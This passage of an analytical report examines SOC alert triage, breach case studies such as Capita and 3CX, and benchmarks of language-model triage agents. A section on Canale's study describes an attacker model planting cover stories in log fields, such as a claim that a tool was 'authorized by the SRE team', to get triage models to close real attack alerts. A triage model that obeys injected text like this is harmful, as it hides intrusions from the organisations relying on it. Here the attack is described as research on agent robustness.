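A review of the wider literature by Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, doesn't settle the matter either. They started with 457 publications on what influences the response to security incidents and kept 105 studies, covering work up to mid-2024. They left out studies that dealt only with detecting or analysing incidents, which would exclude much research on triage. They also count anything that could help or hinder a response as an "influencing factor", so a performance metric can be included because the people in one study found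 it confusing, even if no one measured its effect on missed attacks.

### What "99% false positives" means

The title of the paper by Alahmadi and colleagues, *99% False Positives*, comes from one interview, in which a lead analyst at an outside provider estimated that 99% of the alarms there were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". This is one person's impression of one workplace. Most of these alarms were benign triggers, so the figure describes the alerts more than the quality of the tools.

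Ten of the survey's participants gave figures for the alerts they handled, and the share that were real varied widely. One found a real threat in about 1 of every 100 alerts, while another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200. An analyst who closed every alert unread would be right about 99% of the time in the first job and 75% of the time in the second.

The distinction between false alarms and benign triggers may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about false positives. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Kokulu and colleagues (2019) interviewed SOC staff and found that they did not see false positives as a significant problem. In the later survey, 14 of the 20 participants agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 said that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts. Yet only 6 agreed that these systems are inadequate at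 detecting attacks, so people can find the alerts exhausting and still think that the tools work.

One interviewee had a customer that sold a "drop table", probably a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers sometimes try to run such commands through websites. Each sale set off an alarm for this kind of attack. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off, because a real attack would look similar. An analyst who has closed the alarm two hundred times has good reason to expect another sale, and will probably look less carefully at the next one.

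Researchers call this alert fatigue or desensitisation, and volume is only one cause. Interviewees said they lose respect for alarms that come without a reason, and one said a vague description can leave an analyst unable to confirm whether anything bad has happened. The interviewees had much more respect for alarms that their own team had designed and that combined several sources of evidence.

### How fatigue and pressure produce different errors

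Fatigue and pressure to close tickets may both cause analysts to miss attacks. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, explains how the two should produce different patterns of errors.

Suppose an analyst forms a suspicion score for each alert and escalates those above some bar $b$. Scores for harmless alerts average 0 and scores for attacks average $d$, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The larger $d$ is, the better the analyst can tell the two apart. Then

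$$\text{missed-attack rate} = \Phi(b-d), \qquad \text{share of harmless alerts escalated} = 1-\Phi(b)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. Fatigue should mainly lower $d$, because a tired analyst reads less carefully. A closure target should mainly raise $b$, because the analyst now wants more evidence before escalating. Here is what happens with invented values for 1,000 alerts, 10 of them from attacks:

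| Analyst | $d$ | $b$ | Attacks missed, of 10 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, no closure target | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 157 |
| Tired, no closure target | 1 | 1 | 5 | 157 |
| Rested, pressed to close | 2 | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| Rested, making the fewest total errors | 2 | 3.3 | 9 | 0.5 |

The tired analyst and the one under pressure both miss half the attacks, but the tired one still escalates 157 harmless alerts, while the other escalates only 23. Going by the workload figures, a manager would see nothing wrong with the tired analyst and might promote the one under pressure.

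The analyst in the last row, who has no fatigue or closure target, misses nine attacks out of ten by trying to be right as often as possible. This analyst's accuracy is 99.05%, barely above the 99.0% that someone would get by closing every alert. The first analyst catches most of the attacks but has an accuracy of only 84%. Managers who replace a speed target with plain accuracy could therefore make matters worse.

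Laboratory studies of visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, have found that people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, possibly because they require more evidence before reporting one. This finding may not carry over fully to triage, where an analyst can run more searches and ask a colleague, and where the evidence may be in a log that nobody has opened. Fatigue itself could also make analysts require more evidence before escalating, since closing an alert is usually less work than writing up an escalation, as well as making them worse at telling real threats from false alarms. An experiment could separate the effects of fatigue from those of closure targets by giving analysts the same mix of alerts with known answers and varying the workload and the closure target independently.

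Alert volume alone can also force analysts to close tickets early, even when they are neither tired nor chasing a target. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, the participants who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in large enterprises with fewer than 20 analysts. If 20 analysts split 100,000 alerts evenly over an eight-hour day, they would have less than six seconds for each one. In practice, software combines many of these alerts into fewer alarms before analysts see them, so nobody works quite that fast. But where the workload is anywhere near this heavy, removing the closure target won't give analysts time to investigate.

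Triage agents could help here. In the earlier example of an agent that escalates 50 alerts out of 1,000, attacks rose from 1% to 12% of the analysts' queue. Analysts with a shorter queue and a higher share of attacks have less reason to expect that the next alert is harmless. That improves their work on the alerts they receive, but it doesn't help them catch the attacks that the agent closed.

### What the surveys count

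The SANS survey is the best-known source on which metrics SOCs use. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports that 70% of respondents named the number of incidents handled as a metric their SOC uses, and that it is also the top metric for setting SOC budgets. Only about 150 of the 444 participants completed the section on metrics, so the 70% probably represents about 105 people. The security vendor Horizon3.ai sponsored the survey, and nearly a fifth of the 444 participants work in the cybersecurity industry.

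Crowley calls the ten-year run of this metric "measurement inertia". A rising count could mean the SOC is improving or the threats are getting worse, and a board can't tell which from the number alone. He prefers to measure the time from detection to containment, how thoroughly the SOC removes an attacker, and the share of incidents that were avoidable. These better measure how a SOC handles the incidents it knows about, but none would register an attack that an analyst closed as a false positive.

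The link to budgets complicates Chismon's argument. If a SOC's funding rises with the number of incidents it handles, its managers have a reason to record more incidents, perhaps by treating several related alerts as separate cases. That differs from dismissing alerts and could even favour escalating them. The effect depends largely on whether the SOC chooses to count an incident as "handled" when an analyst closes the ticket in ten seconds as a false positive.

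SOCs may keep using simple counts partly because better figures take work to produce. In *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, Crowley (2025) found that 69% of SOCs report their metrics entirely or mostly by hand, and nearly half of respondents said this takes too much time. Someone assembling a monthly report by hand will naturally start with numbers already in the ticket system.

The 2026 survey also suggests that managers may not know how their decisions look to analysts. Of 69 security leaders, 59% said that management pays close attention to the SOC's needs in hiring and keeping staff, but only 32% of practitioners agreed. The two groups answered separate surveys and may have come from different organisations. The question was also about staffing, so the answers are at best indirect evidence that leaders would miss a harmful closure target.

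### Belief in gaming and measurements of it

None of these interviews or surveys measures metric gaming. The fieldwork found that analysts feel pressure to produce good numbers, and the SANS surveys show which numbers SOCs report. Chismon and the vendors add the claim that analysts respond by closing alerts they should have investigated. This is plausible, and people who have run SOCs for years may well have seen it happen. But someone who discovers a wrongly closed alert can easily blame the metric when the analyst was tired, lacked the right logs or made an honest mistake.

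A SOC could test this fairly directly by dropping the closure target for a random half of its shifts and keeping everything else the same. Reviewers who didn't know which shift had closed an alert would then reinvestigate a sample from each. If the shifts with the target wrongly closed more attacks, the target would be the likely cause. The reviewers would have to work fairly quickly, because the organisations that Bridges and colleagues interviewed typically kept data from their computers for three to six months before moving it to cheaper storage or losing easy access to it. Real attacks are so rare that the SOC would probably also need simulated ones to get a clear answer.

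Until someone does this, the human evidence does not prove that closure targets cause missed attacks, and it cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect. It also does not show that the effect is small, because closed alerts are so rarely reviewed again.

### Why analysts' closures matter for agents

An agent that learns from analysts' past decisions can pick up the effects of alert fatigue and closure targets, even if it is subject to neither.

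A ticket marked "false positive" may record a false alarm or a benign trigger. An engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that customers also use the term for accurate alarms about activity they already know about. Sometimes the analyst couldn't see enough to judge. One interviewee said that analysts working for security-sensitive customers may never see diagrams of the network they monitor, because they lack the clearance. The ticket may look the same in each case. An agent that learns from one company's decision to tolerate a vulnerable version of Java could wrongly close the same alert at a company that would want to fix the vulnerability.

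Suppose a developer trains one agent on the decisions of the rested analyst in the table above and another on those of the analyst under pressure to close, and each agent learns to copy its analyst perfectly. Both score 100% when the developer tests them against their own analysts' records, although the first misses 16% of attacks and the second misses 50%. The second may even look like the better product because it sends analysts far fewer harmless alerts.

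This also makes the cause of early closure harder to identify. The second agent has no closure target in its instructions and no reward for speed, so changing its stated target might make no difference. Researchers could then reasonably conclude that the agent lacks skill, even though the metric caused the problem by shaping the human decisions the agent learned to copy. To discover this, they would need to know how managers were judging the analysts at the time those tickets were closed, which the tickets are unlikely to record.

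## What breach investigations show about mishandled alerts

A SOC can mishandle an alert about a real attack by leaving it in the queue or by closing it as harmless. Both errors give the attacker more time, but leaving the alert in the queue worsens the SOC's time metrics, while quickly closing it can improve them. Regulators and breached companies have reported examples of both.

### An alert left waiting

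Capita runs services such as pension administration for other organisations. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined it £14 million over a 2023 attack in which hackers stole data about 6.6 million people. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) has a detailed timeline:

- **22 March, 07:52.** An employee unknowingly downloaded a malicious file.
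- **08:00.** Security software on the device raised a "P2" alert, the second-highest of Capita's four priority levels.
- **About 08:50.** The SOC received an automatic notice that it had missed its response target.
- **12:21.** The attacker logged in with a domain administrator account, which gives wide control over a company's network.
- **23 March, 13:06.** The security software detected malware decrypting passwords saved in the device's browsers.
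- **24 March, 18:07.** The SOC quarantined the device, 58 hours and 7 minutes after the alert.
- **29 to 30 March.** The attacker copied nearly a terabyte of data.
- **31 March.** The attacker deployed ransomware and reset the passwords of 59,359 accounts.

The alert would have been hard to misread because it was in plain English and identified the device. Capita also had a written procedure for handling it.

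Capita aimed to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within an hour. The ICO judged this target reasonable after comparing it with those of 16 similar services, which ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over an hour. But in each month from November 2022 to March 2023, Capita's SOC responded to only 19% to 29% of P2 alerts within an hour. It often had one analyst on shift, when three would be typical for an organisation of Capita's size.

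Capita said it was dealing with an unusually high number of alerts, and P2 alerts in March were double the average for the previous six months. But the SOC had met its target even less often in December and January, when there were far fewer alerts, so the ICO did not accept that the increase explained the delay.

The attacker took over the administrator account 4 hours and 21 minutes after the alert. The ICO found that if Capita had quarantined the device within four hours, it would probably have confined the attack to that device and prevented the theft. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), Capita had also not separated its administrator accounts into tiers, despite at least three warnings about this. Separating them would have made it harder for the attacker to spread. Still, the finding about the delay is fairly convincing, because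 a response within the one-hour target would have come more than three hours before the account takeover.

This is a strong case for measuring speed. A triage agent that escalated the alert within a minute might have prevented the breach. But someone would still have had to act on the escalation. With one analyst on shift, it could have waited again, though probably in a much shorter queue.

Capita's figures accurately recorded a low on-time rate, so its managers also knew that the SOC was struggling. They asked for more funding in September 2022, and Capita approved it in January 2023. Capita told the ICO that its targets were deliberately ambitious, carried no contractual bonus or penalty, and served mainly to improve performance and track progress.

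If Capita had installed an agent that closed every P2 alert within a minute, and a closure counted as a response, its on-time rate would have risen to 100%, but the attacker could have had much longer than 58 hours.

*Preventing core technical failures lessons from the Capita breach*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, advises companies to measure both time to triage and time to containment for high-priority alerts, and to report the results to the risk committee. Containment time is harder to game than triage time, because closing an alert doesn't isolate a device. But like other response times, it leaves out attacks that an analyst has dismissed.

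### Alerts dismissed as false or already dealt with

On the day Capita's alert was raised, customers of the phone software company 3CX began receiving alerts about its desktop app. Attackers had tampered with the app before 3CX released it as an official update. SentinelOne (2023), whose security software many of these customers used, saw detections spike from 22 March 2023. Its software flagged the app's behaviour as suspicious and blocked it.

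Some customers asked about this on 3CX's user forum. Moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told customers to contact that company, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*. 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later told The Register why the company had dismissed the alerts, in comments quoted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). Staff had checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus engines, and it "gave our app the all clear". A second check a few days later gave the same result. Galea added that such alerts were "not unusual for VoIP apps", meaning apps that make calls over the internet.

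3CX did investigate, but its test was poorly suited to this kind of attack. Antivirus engines that scan a file largely look for signs of known malware, while SentinelOne had reacted to what the app did when it ran. A clean scan is reassuring only if the scan would probably have caught the malware.

Suppose there was a 5% chance that the app was malicious, and that 90% of new malware passes such a scan, compared with 99% of harmless files. A clean result then lowers the chance only to

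$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.99} \approx 4.6\%$$

These invented numbers illustrate how little the scan could help determine whether there was an attack. By contrast, checking the employee's phone in the earlier Singapore login example cut the chance of an attack about a hundredfold. The second scan probably added little to the first, because malware that the engines don't recognise on Monday may well go undetected again on Thursday.

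Many of 3CX's customers made the same mistake. Fortinet, another security company, reports that many organisations took the detections for false positives and exempted the app in their security software. ReversingLabs reports that firms managing security for other companies did this too. Exempting the app does more damage than closing one alert, because it can stop the software from blocking the app and prevent future alerts about it. The SOC's alert count then falls, which looks like an improvement.

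Blocking a phone app can also do harm by leaving a company unable to take calls. For this reason, the security firm Huntress chose not to isolate the affected machines automatically, even after the attack became public. Huntress' *3CX VoIP software compromise supply chain threats* records that the firm had by then sent out 2,783 incident reports about the tampered app.

3CX told customers to uninstall the app after the security company CrowdStrike gave it full details of the attack on 29 March. The malware could download a further program that collected system information and browser data. 3CX maintained that the vast majority of machines with the tampered files were never infected. But ReversingLabs cites a Kaspersky analysis that linked the attack to a rise in infections with a backdoor, mainly at cryptocurrency firms.

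On 1 April 2020 an employee of Interserve, a British construction group, opened a phishing email and installed malware. According to the ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice*, the company's security software removed some of the files and reported success, but nobody checked whether any malware remained. Interserve gave the software's report as the reason its security team did not investigate. Staff thought the software had already dealt with the alert; they had not judged it to be false.

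The attacker still had access and took over a server two days later. At the start of May, the attacker compromised 283 systems, uninstalled the antivirus software and encrypted four databases containing personal data on up to 113,000 current and former employees. The ICO fined Interserve £4.4 million.

The ICO's *Biggest cyber risk is complacency not hackers* (2022) states that a thorough investigation would have found that the attacker still had access. But the penalty notice lists six failings besides the missing investigation, including outdated operating systems and too many administrator accounts. The ICO accepted that no failing, taken alone, necessarily caused the breach. This is a weaker finding than the one against Capita, where the ICO concluded that the delay itself probably led to the theft.

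Interserve's own rules required a specialist to look for the root cause after a security incident. If an agent had closed the alert because the malware files were gone, it would have been right about the files, but the SOC needed to know whether the attacker was gone.

Capita may have made a similar mistake after its long delay. It released the quarantined device on 28 March, after the suspect file had gone and an antivirus scan had come back clean. By then the attacker had been using an administrator account elsewhere on the network for six days. Capita's procedure required analysts to find out how far an attack had spread, but the ICO could not establish whether anyone had done so. Capita said it kept monitoring the device, but that would not have revealed what the attacker was doing on other machines.

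### How long each mistake lasted

It isn't always clear whether an alert went unreviewed or someone dismissed it. In 2022 hackers stole about 520 gigabytes of data from the Australian health insurer Medibank, including customers' health information. The country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, took the company to court in June 2024, alleging failures that affected 9.7 million people. In its court filing, *Australian Information Commissioner v Medibank Private Limited* (2024), the regulator alleges that security software sent alerts to a Medibank security mailbox on about 24 and 25 August 2022, and that neither Medibank nor its service provider "appropriately triaged or escalated" them.

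The filing gives no reason. Perhaps nobody opened the emails, or someone read them and decided they were harmless. FST's *OAIC pursues court action against cyber-hacked Medibank* reported that Medibank said it would defend the case, so the regulator's claims remain allegations.

The four organisations took very different lengths of time to return to the problem:

| Organisation | First known alert | What brought attention back to it | Time between |
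|---|---|---|---|
| Capita | 22 March 2023 | The SOC reached the alert and quarantined the device | 58 hours |
| 3CX | 22 March 2023 | CrowdStrike gave the company details of the attack | 7 days |
| Interserve | About 1 April 2020 | Staff found a message on a server during routine maintenance | About a month |
| Medibank (alleged) | About 24 August 2022 | The security team investigated a later alert | About 7 weeks |

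There is good reason to expect an attack to last longer when its alert is dismissed than when it is left in a queue, though four cases are too few to show that this is usually true. Capita's alert was still open, so an analyst eventually got to it. 3CX and Interserve thought they had finished with theirs. 3CX learned otherwise from an outside company, and Interserve from the damage.

Yet a delay raises MTTR far more than a wrong dismissal does. In the earlier example of a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day and an MTTR of 3.99 minutes, one extra alert left open for 58 hours adds about 3.5 minutes and nearly doubles the average. Wrongly dismissing that alert after a minute would hardly change the average.

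MTTR can also miss an alert for as long as it stays open, because the average includes only closed alerts. An alert in an unread mailbox might never be counted. Capita's measure, the share of alerts answered within an hour, is better in this respect because an alert can count as late as soon as the hour is up. A SOC that relies on MTTR should therefore also track the age of its open alerts.

### What the case reports leave out

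Investigators usually study an alert because a breach followed. Capita answered roughly three in four P2 alerts late for months, and most of those delays presumably did no harm. Many companies that dismiss an alert about a phone app are right to do so. These cases show that delays and dismissals can both be disastrous, but nobody has counted the similar decisions that turned out well, so we can't tell how often disaster follows.

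Breach investigations probably also make delays look more common relative to wrong dismissals than they are. The ICO could take Capita's late responses, month by month, from the company's records, but wrong dismissals leave no such record. Data protection regulators look mainly at breaches of personal data, so their reports are a poor guide to attacks in which hackers stole trade secrets or were preparing sabotage.

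The recorded reasons also deserve some caution, because Interserve gave its explanation to a regulator that was investigating it, and Galea gave his to a journalist after his company's mistake had become public. Both explanations are plausible, and neither Interserve nor Galea mentioned a target for closing alerts. Capita's targets rewarded speed, but it was slow to act on its alert. These cases therefore neither confirm nor rule out that ticket metrics cause analysts to dismiss alerts. The regulators had to decide whether each company had taken reasonable security measures, which did not require finding out what an analyst was thinking.

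These accounts describe how people and conventional security software handled alerts in breaches between 2020 and 2023. None describes a triage agent closing the decisive alert, but they are still useful for predicting where agents might help or fail. An agent would probably have read Capita's alert within minutes. But it could have made the same mistake as 3CX if it trusted a clean scan, or as Interserve if it took "malware removed" to mean that the attack was over.

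If an agent closes an alert about a real breach, investigators could rerun that alert with and without a closure target in the agent's instructions, which they can't do with an analyst who remembers what happened. To make this possible, the SOC would have to keep the original logs, the exact version of the model and the instructions it had at the time.

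## Benchmark tests of agents that decide whether to close an alert

Researchers can test an agent on many alerts by rerunning recorded logs in which the attacks are already known and counting how many attack alerts the agent closes. The most detailed test of this kind is ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026.

### Four days of replayed logs

The team took four days of logs from a public dataset recorded during staged attacks and fed them, in order, into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM system. Wazuh's rules raised alerts as they would have at the time. The team sampled 1,247 of these alerts and used the dataset's list of attack events to label 225 as attacks and 1,022 as harmless.

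An agent starts with only one alert. It can search for related alerts, look up activity involving an address or a user name, count alerts over a period, and look for unusual spikes. It chooses its searches and when to stop, then escalates or closes the alert and gives a reason, without ever seeing the correct answer.

The team tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Some counts in the table were calculated from the published rates and totals.

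| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts closed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own decision, revises it | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search, up to five | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
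| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, writes checking questions, answers them, revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best, and the statistical tests support its lead over each of the others. It used about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per alert, while CoVe used more than 33,000 and missed the most attacks.

Attack alerts made up 18% of the sample, but the five approaches sent only 8.5% to 14% of alerts to analysts, so all of them necessarily missed some attacks. Self-Consistency sent the fewest alerts, 8.5%, but missed 31 more attack alerts than Direct-Prompt.

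Direct-Prompt missed 91 attack alerts and needlessly escalated one harmless one. In the earlier model of human analysts, these figures correspond to a $d$ of about 3.3 and a bar $b$ of about 3.1. That would mean the agent could tell the two kinds of alert apart well but required far too much evidence before escalating. Lowering the bar to 2 would cut the misses to about 20 but escalate about 22 more harmless alerts. This estimate is rough, because it depends on a single false alarm and assumes bell-shaped scores, which nobody has checked for agents. But GPT-4.1 was capable of better triage, since the same team's redesigned system, AIDA, missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts when using it.

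### What happened during the investigations

The team kept a full transcript of all 6,235 investigations (five for each alert). The clearest pattern is that agents closed attack alerts far more often when none of their searches found a record. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts in that case, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found a record. The figures were 96.2% and 37.6% for Self-Refine, and 80.0% and 27.6% for Direct-Prompt.

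An empty search is sometimes good evidence. If an agent looks for failed logins on an account and there are none, nobody was guessing its password. But none of the five approaches included a step to check whether the search had covered the right name and time period.

In 1,148 investigations, the agent closed the alert without retrieving any records. Of these closures, 211 (18.4%) were of attack alerts, which made up 18.0% of the whole sample. Finding no records therefore barely changed the probability that an alert was an attack.

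A SOC might never notice this habit, because most alerts are harmless. Even in this benchmark, where attacks were unusually common, 937 of the 1,148 closures were correct.

More searching didn't fix the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. This is a correlation, and some attacks may leave few traces, which would make them hard to spot however well the agent searched. But a comparison with Direct-Prompt suggests that the searches themselves mattered. ReAct more often found no records, but the two approaches judged about equally well when they had records to read. Of the 120 attack alerts on which both found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79.

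Asking the agent to check its own work made its decisions worse. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. CoVe changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 correct ones wrong.

The two kinds of review caused different errors, and only CoVe's caused many more early closures. CoVe's review reduced the number of attack alerts it caught from 121 to 67. Self-Refine's review mostly added false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65, and lost a net six attack alerts. In 74 of its 95 reversals, the agent had found no new record and changed its decision after rereading the same evidence.

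A careful agent would investigate more before closing an alert than before escalating it, but none of the five approaches did so consistently. The number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%. Four of the five ran fewer searches that returned records before closing. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 such searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

The approaches also tended to miss different attacks. All five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, and at least one caught each of the other 199. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would therefore have caught 88% of the attack alerts. It would have paid for five investigations per alert and sent analysts 342 alerts, or 27% of the sample, 143 of them harmless. That is a heavy load, but the combined result shows that the logs held enough evidence to catch most of the attacks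 that each agent missed.

### Closing an alert and losing an attack

All 225 attack alerts came from one staged campaign, in which someone searched a web server for hidden pages, probed a WordPress site for weaknesses and then sought greater access. The 40.4% figure therefore doesn't mean that 40% of intruders would go undetected. Even CoVe escalated 67 of these alerts, so an analyst would have heard about the intruder many times.

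Canale's November 2026 study, the source of the closing thresholds given earlier, counts both closed alerts and lost attacks. He simulated a company with 200 people, 343 devices and 35 log sources, modelling it on what Google has published about its own infrastructure. He planted 26 types of attack in it, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as emergency repairs and nightly backups.

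Software narrows the events down before any language model is involved. On a typical day, about 420,000 events produce some 4,700 suspicious signals. A scoring system combines the signals about each person, device or service and raises a "fused" alert when the combined risk is high enough. This leaves about 85 alerts a day for the model. The model receives each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background, such as who owns the device. These tests used the looser of the two closing thresholds, which requires 70% confidence in a "benign" verdict.

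In Canale's terms, an attack case is one planted attack with all its events. If a case sets off three alerts and the model closes two, the model has closed two attack alerts, but an analyst can still find the attack through the third. The case is lost only if the model leaves no alert open that would lead an analyst to the attack.

Over a day and a half of simulated activity there were 73 attack cases. The scoring system detected 39 of them, and the other 34 never reached the model. Canale tested Google's small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and its larger Gemini 4, with no special training for the task:

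| | No model | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 | Gemini 4 with search tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| Attack alerts closed | none | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 | 18 of 46 |
| Attack cases lost | none | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 | 9 of 39 |

Without search tools, both models removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also left analysts with no alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier software had caught.

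Gemini 4 closed 36% of the attack alerts it saw and lost 31% of the cases, meaning it closed every alert for those attacks. If each closure were independent, it would lose 13% of attacks with two alerts and 5% of attacks with three. Either most cases had only one alert, or the model tended to close all the alerts from the same attack. The second explanation is plausible because the same innocent explanation would seem to fit each alert.

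Missing evidence was part of the problem. When Canale removed the background tables from flash-lite's input, the share of all attack cases that reached analysts fell from 30% to 21%, with no change in false positives. Adding search tools raised flash-lite's share from 30% to 47%, but false positives also rose, from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. The models never cited an event that was absent from their input, and when they handled real attacks, more than half of the events they cited belonged to the attack.

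The models also closed alerts too readily when given innocent explanations. Canale had another model play an attacker who could write text into fields a real intruder would control, such as a program's command line. The attacker received only the verdict and could try again. Without such text, Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attack cases. With it, the model closed 22% of the rest on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 did better, closing 4 of 28 cases without the text and 17% of the rest after one attempt. Allowing up to four attempts did not increase that share.

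Direct orders such as "classify as benign" rarely worked, but cover stories did. In one, a debugging tool was "authorized by the SRE team for a production hotfix" (SREs are the engineers who keep services running). This complicates the earlier advice that an agent should look for positive evidence of an innocent explanation, because such evidence is useful only if the attacker couldn't have written it. In Dropzone's example, the agent found meetings in Denver in the user's calendar, but an attacker who had taken over the account might have been able to add them.

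A model's stated confidence is a weak safeguard against this. Canale scored the stated confidences with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome (lower is better). The two models scored 0.25 and 0.18, compared with 0.25 for answering "50%" every time.

### What other benchmarks measure

Some well-known security benchmarks contain no decision to close an alert, so a high score on them is weak evidence of whether a model closes alerts too early. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested models from several companies on multiple-choice questions. In the malware part, a model reads a log of what a malicious program did and answers questions about it. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct option and no wrong one, and models got 23% to 34% of these questions right. Every program in this part was malicious,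 so no model could mistakenly call an attack harmless.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an analyst's work. It has agents query 57 tables of logs from a fictional company that suffered eight simulated attacks. Each of the 589 test questions gives the agent one alert as context and asks for a detail connected to another alert in the same attack. This tests whether an agent can trace an attack from one alert to another, which ALERT-BENCH suggests agents do poorly. But every question implies that there is something to find, and an agent doing triage starts without that information.

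Two other benchmarks do include the decision whether to close an alert. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABench, which has 135 alerts, 55 of them from attacks. The four models tested on these alerts, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, performed well overall, in apparent contrast to the results on ALERT-BENCH. SIABench's task is easier in one important way. Each alert comes with a file of about 10,000 packets of the network traffic around it, so the agent already has the relevant evidence and can't look in the wrong place. SIABench also used newer models and different attacks, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the supplied evidence.

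*CORTEX* tested a system of several cooperating agents on investigations from working SOCs, which makes its data more realistic than most. The system reached an F1 score of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with tools, but it took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45. The results tables don't include a missed-attack rate. If precision was perfect, an F1 of 0.78 means a recall of 0.64, so the system could have missed between 0% and 36% of the alerts that needed action.

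The false-positive rate in *CORTEX*, which fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, is also hard to interpret. The paper describes the rate as calculated on alerts the system judged to need no action. Read literally, this is the share of closures that were wrong, and 14.2% would mean that about one closure in seven was a mistake. If the usual definition was intended, the rate is the share of harmless alerts that the system escalated. A SOC choosing a product would need to know which definition was used.

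### Why six alerts prove little

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) includes a small demonstration that compares fixed rules with an agent built on Mistral, a small language model, using six made-up alerts. The rules had a recall of 0.75 and an MTTR of 7.5 minutes. The agent had perfect recall and an MTTR of 6.0 minutes. The survey concludes that triage by such an agent can miss fewer attacks and save time without losing precision.

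MTTR here means "mean time to triage", and the times were simulated. The total saving across the six alerts is nine minutes. With so few alerts, a recall of 0.75 can only mean three out of four attacks caught, so the improvement in recall comes from one alert.

Catching four attacks out of four is also easy to do by luck. If an agent has a missed-attack rate of $m$ and its errors are independent, it catches all of $n$ attacks with probability

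$$(1-m)^n$$

An agent as unreliable as Direct-Prompt, with $m = 0.404$, would get a perfect score on four attacks about one time in eight, and an agent that missed half of all attacks would do so one time in sixteen. To show with 95% confidence that an agent misses fewer than 1% of attacks, a test would need about 300 reasonably independent attack alerts with no misses.

The demonstration shows, as intended, that such an agent can be built. But it would be misleading to quote the perfect recall and 20% faster MTTR as evidence of how agents perform in a SOC.

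### How far the results carry over

The 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH are far from independent. Searches for hidden pages account for 126 and WordPress scanning for 94, leaving five for all other attacks. The sample therefore provides a lot of evidence about how these agents handle web scanning and very little about how they handle stolen passwords, insiders or data theft. Of the 26 alerts that all five approaches missed, two were among these other attacks, which is far too few to generalise from.

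The attack alerts are also unusually easy to separate from the harmless ones. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from these two rules and closing the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. This would fail in most SOCs, because harmless visitors and broken links on a busy public website set off the same rules all day. An agent could therefore score well on this sample through a general suspicion of web errors, with little skill at investigation.

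Canale's simulation covers many more kinds of attack, but the model results above come from a single two-day run. With only 39 detected cases, Gemini 4's true loss rate could plausibly be between 19% and 46%. The simulated company also suffers about 49 attacks a day, more than any real firm of 200 people. Its logs are complete and neatly linked, so a model in a real SOC would often have less information.

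GPT-4.1 was already old when Tsegai and colleagues published. It averaged 0.338 out of 1 on Wu and colleagues' investigation questions, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606, and stronger models have come out since. Newer models also seem to stop early less often. Jajodia and colleagues found that in longer investigations, GPT-4o abandoned a question after a few failed attempts 25.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% for GPT-5. Abandoning a question resembles what ReAct did after two empty searches, though it isn't the same as closing an alert. A rerun of ALERT-BENCH with a current model might well produce a much lower missed-attack rate.

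Newer models probably won't remove the problem altogether. Gemini 4 was current when Canale tested it, and it still lost nearly a third of the detected attacks. He ran it at a low reasoning setting, so it might have done better at a higher one.

### Early closure without a target

The agents in ALERT-BENCH had no speed target or closure quota, and Canale's models had no target in the tests above. The ALERT-BENCH agents weren't short of searches either, since every approach used fewer on average than it was allowed. Agents in both studies tended to close attack alerts too soon even without a target, so these results are not evidence of metric gaming. The simplest explanation is that the agents lacked evidence or misinterpreted what they had. Their original training may have rewarded quick, confident answers, but neither study tested that.

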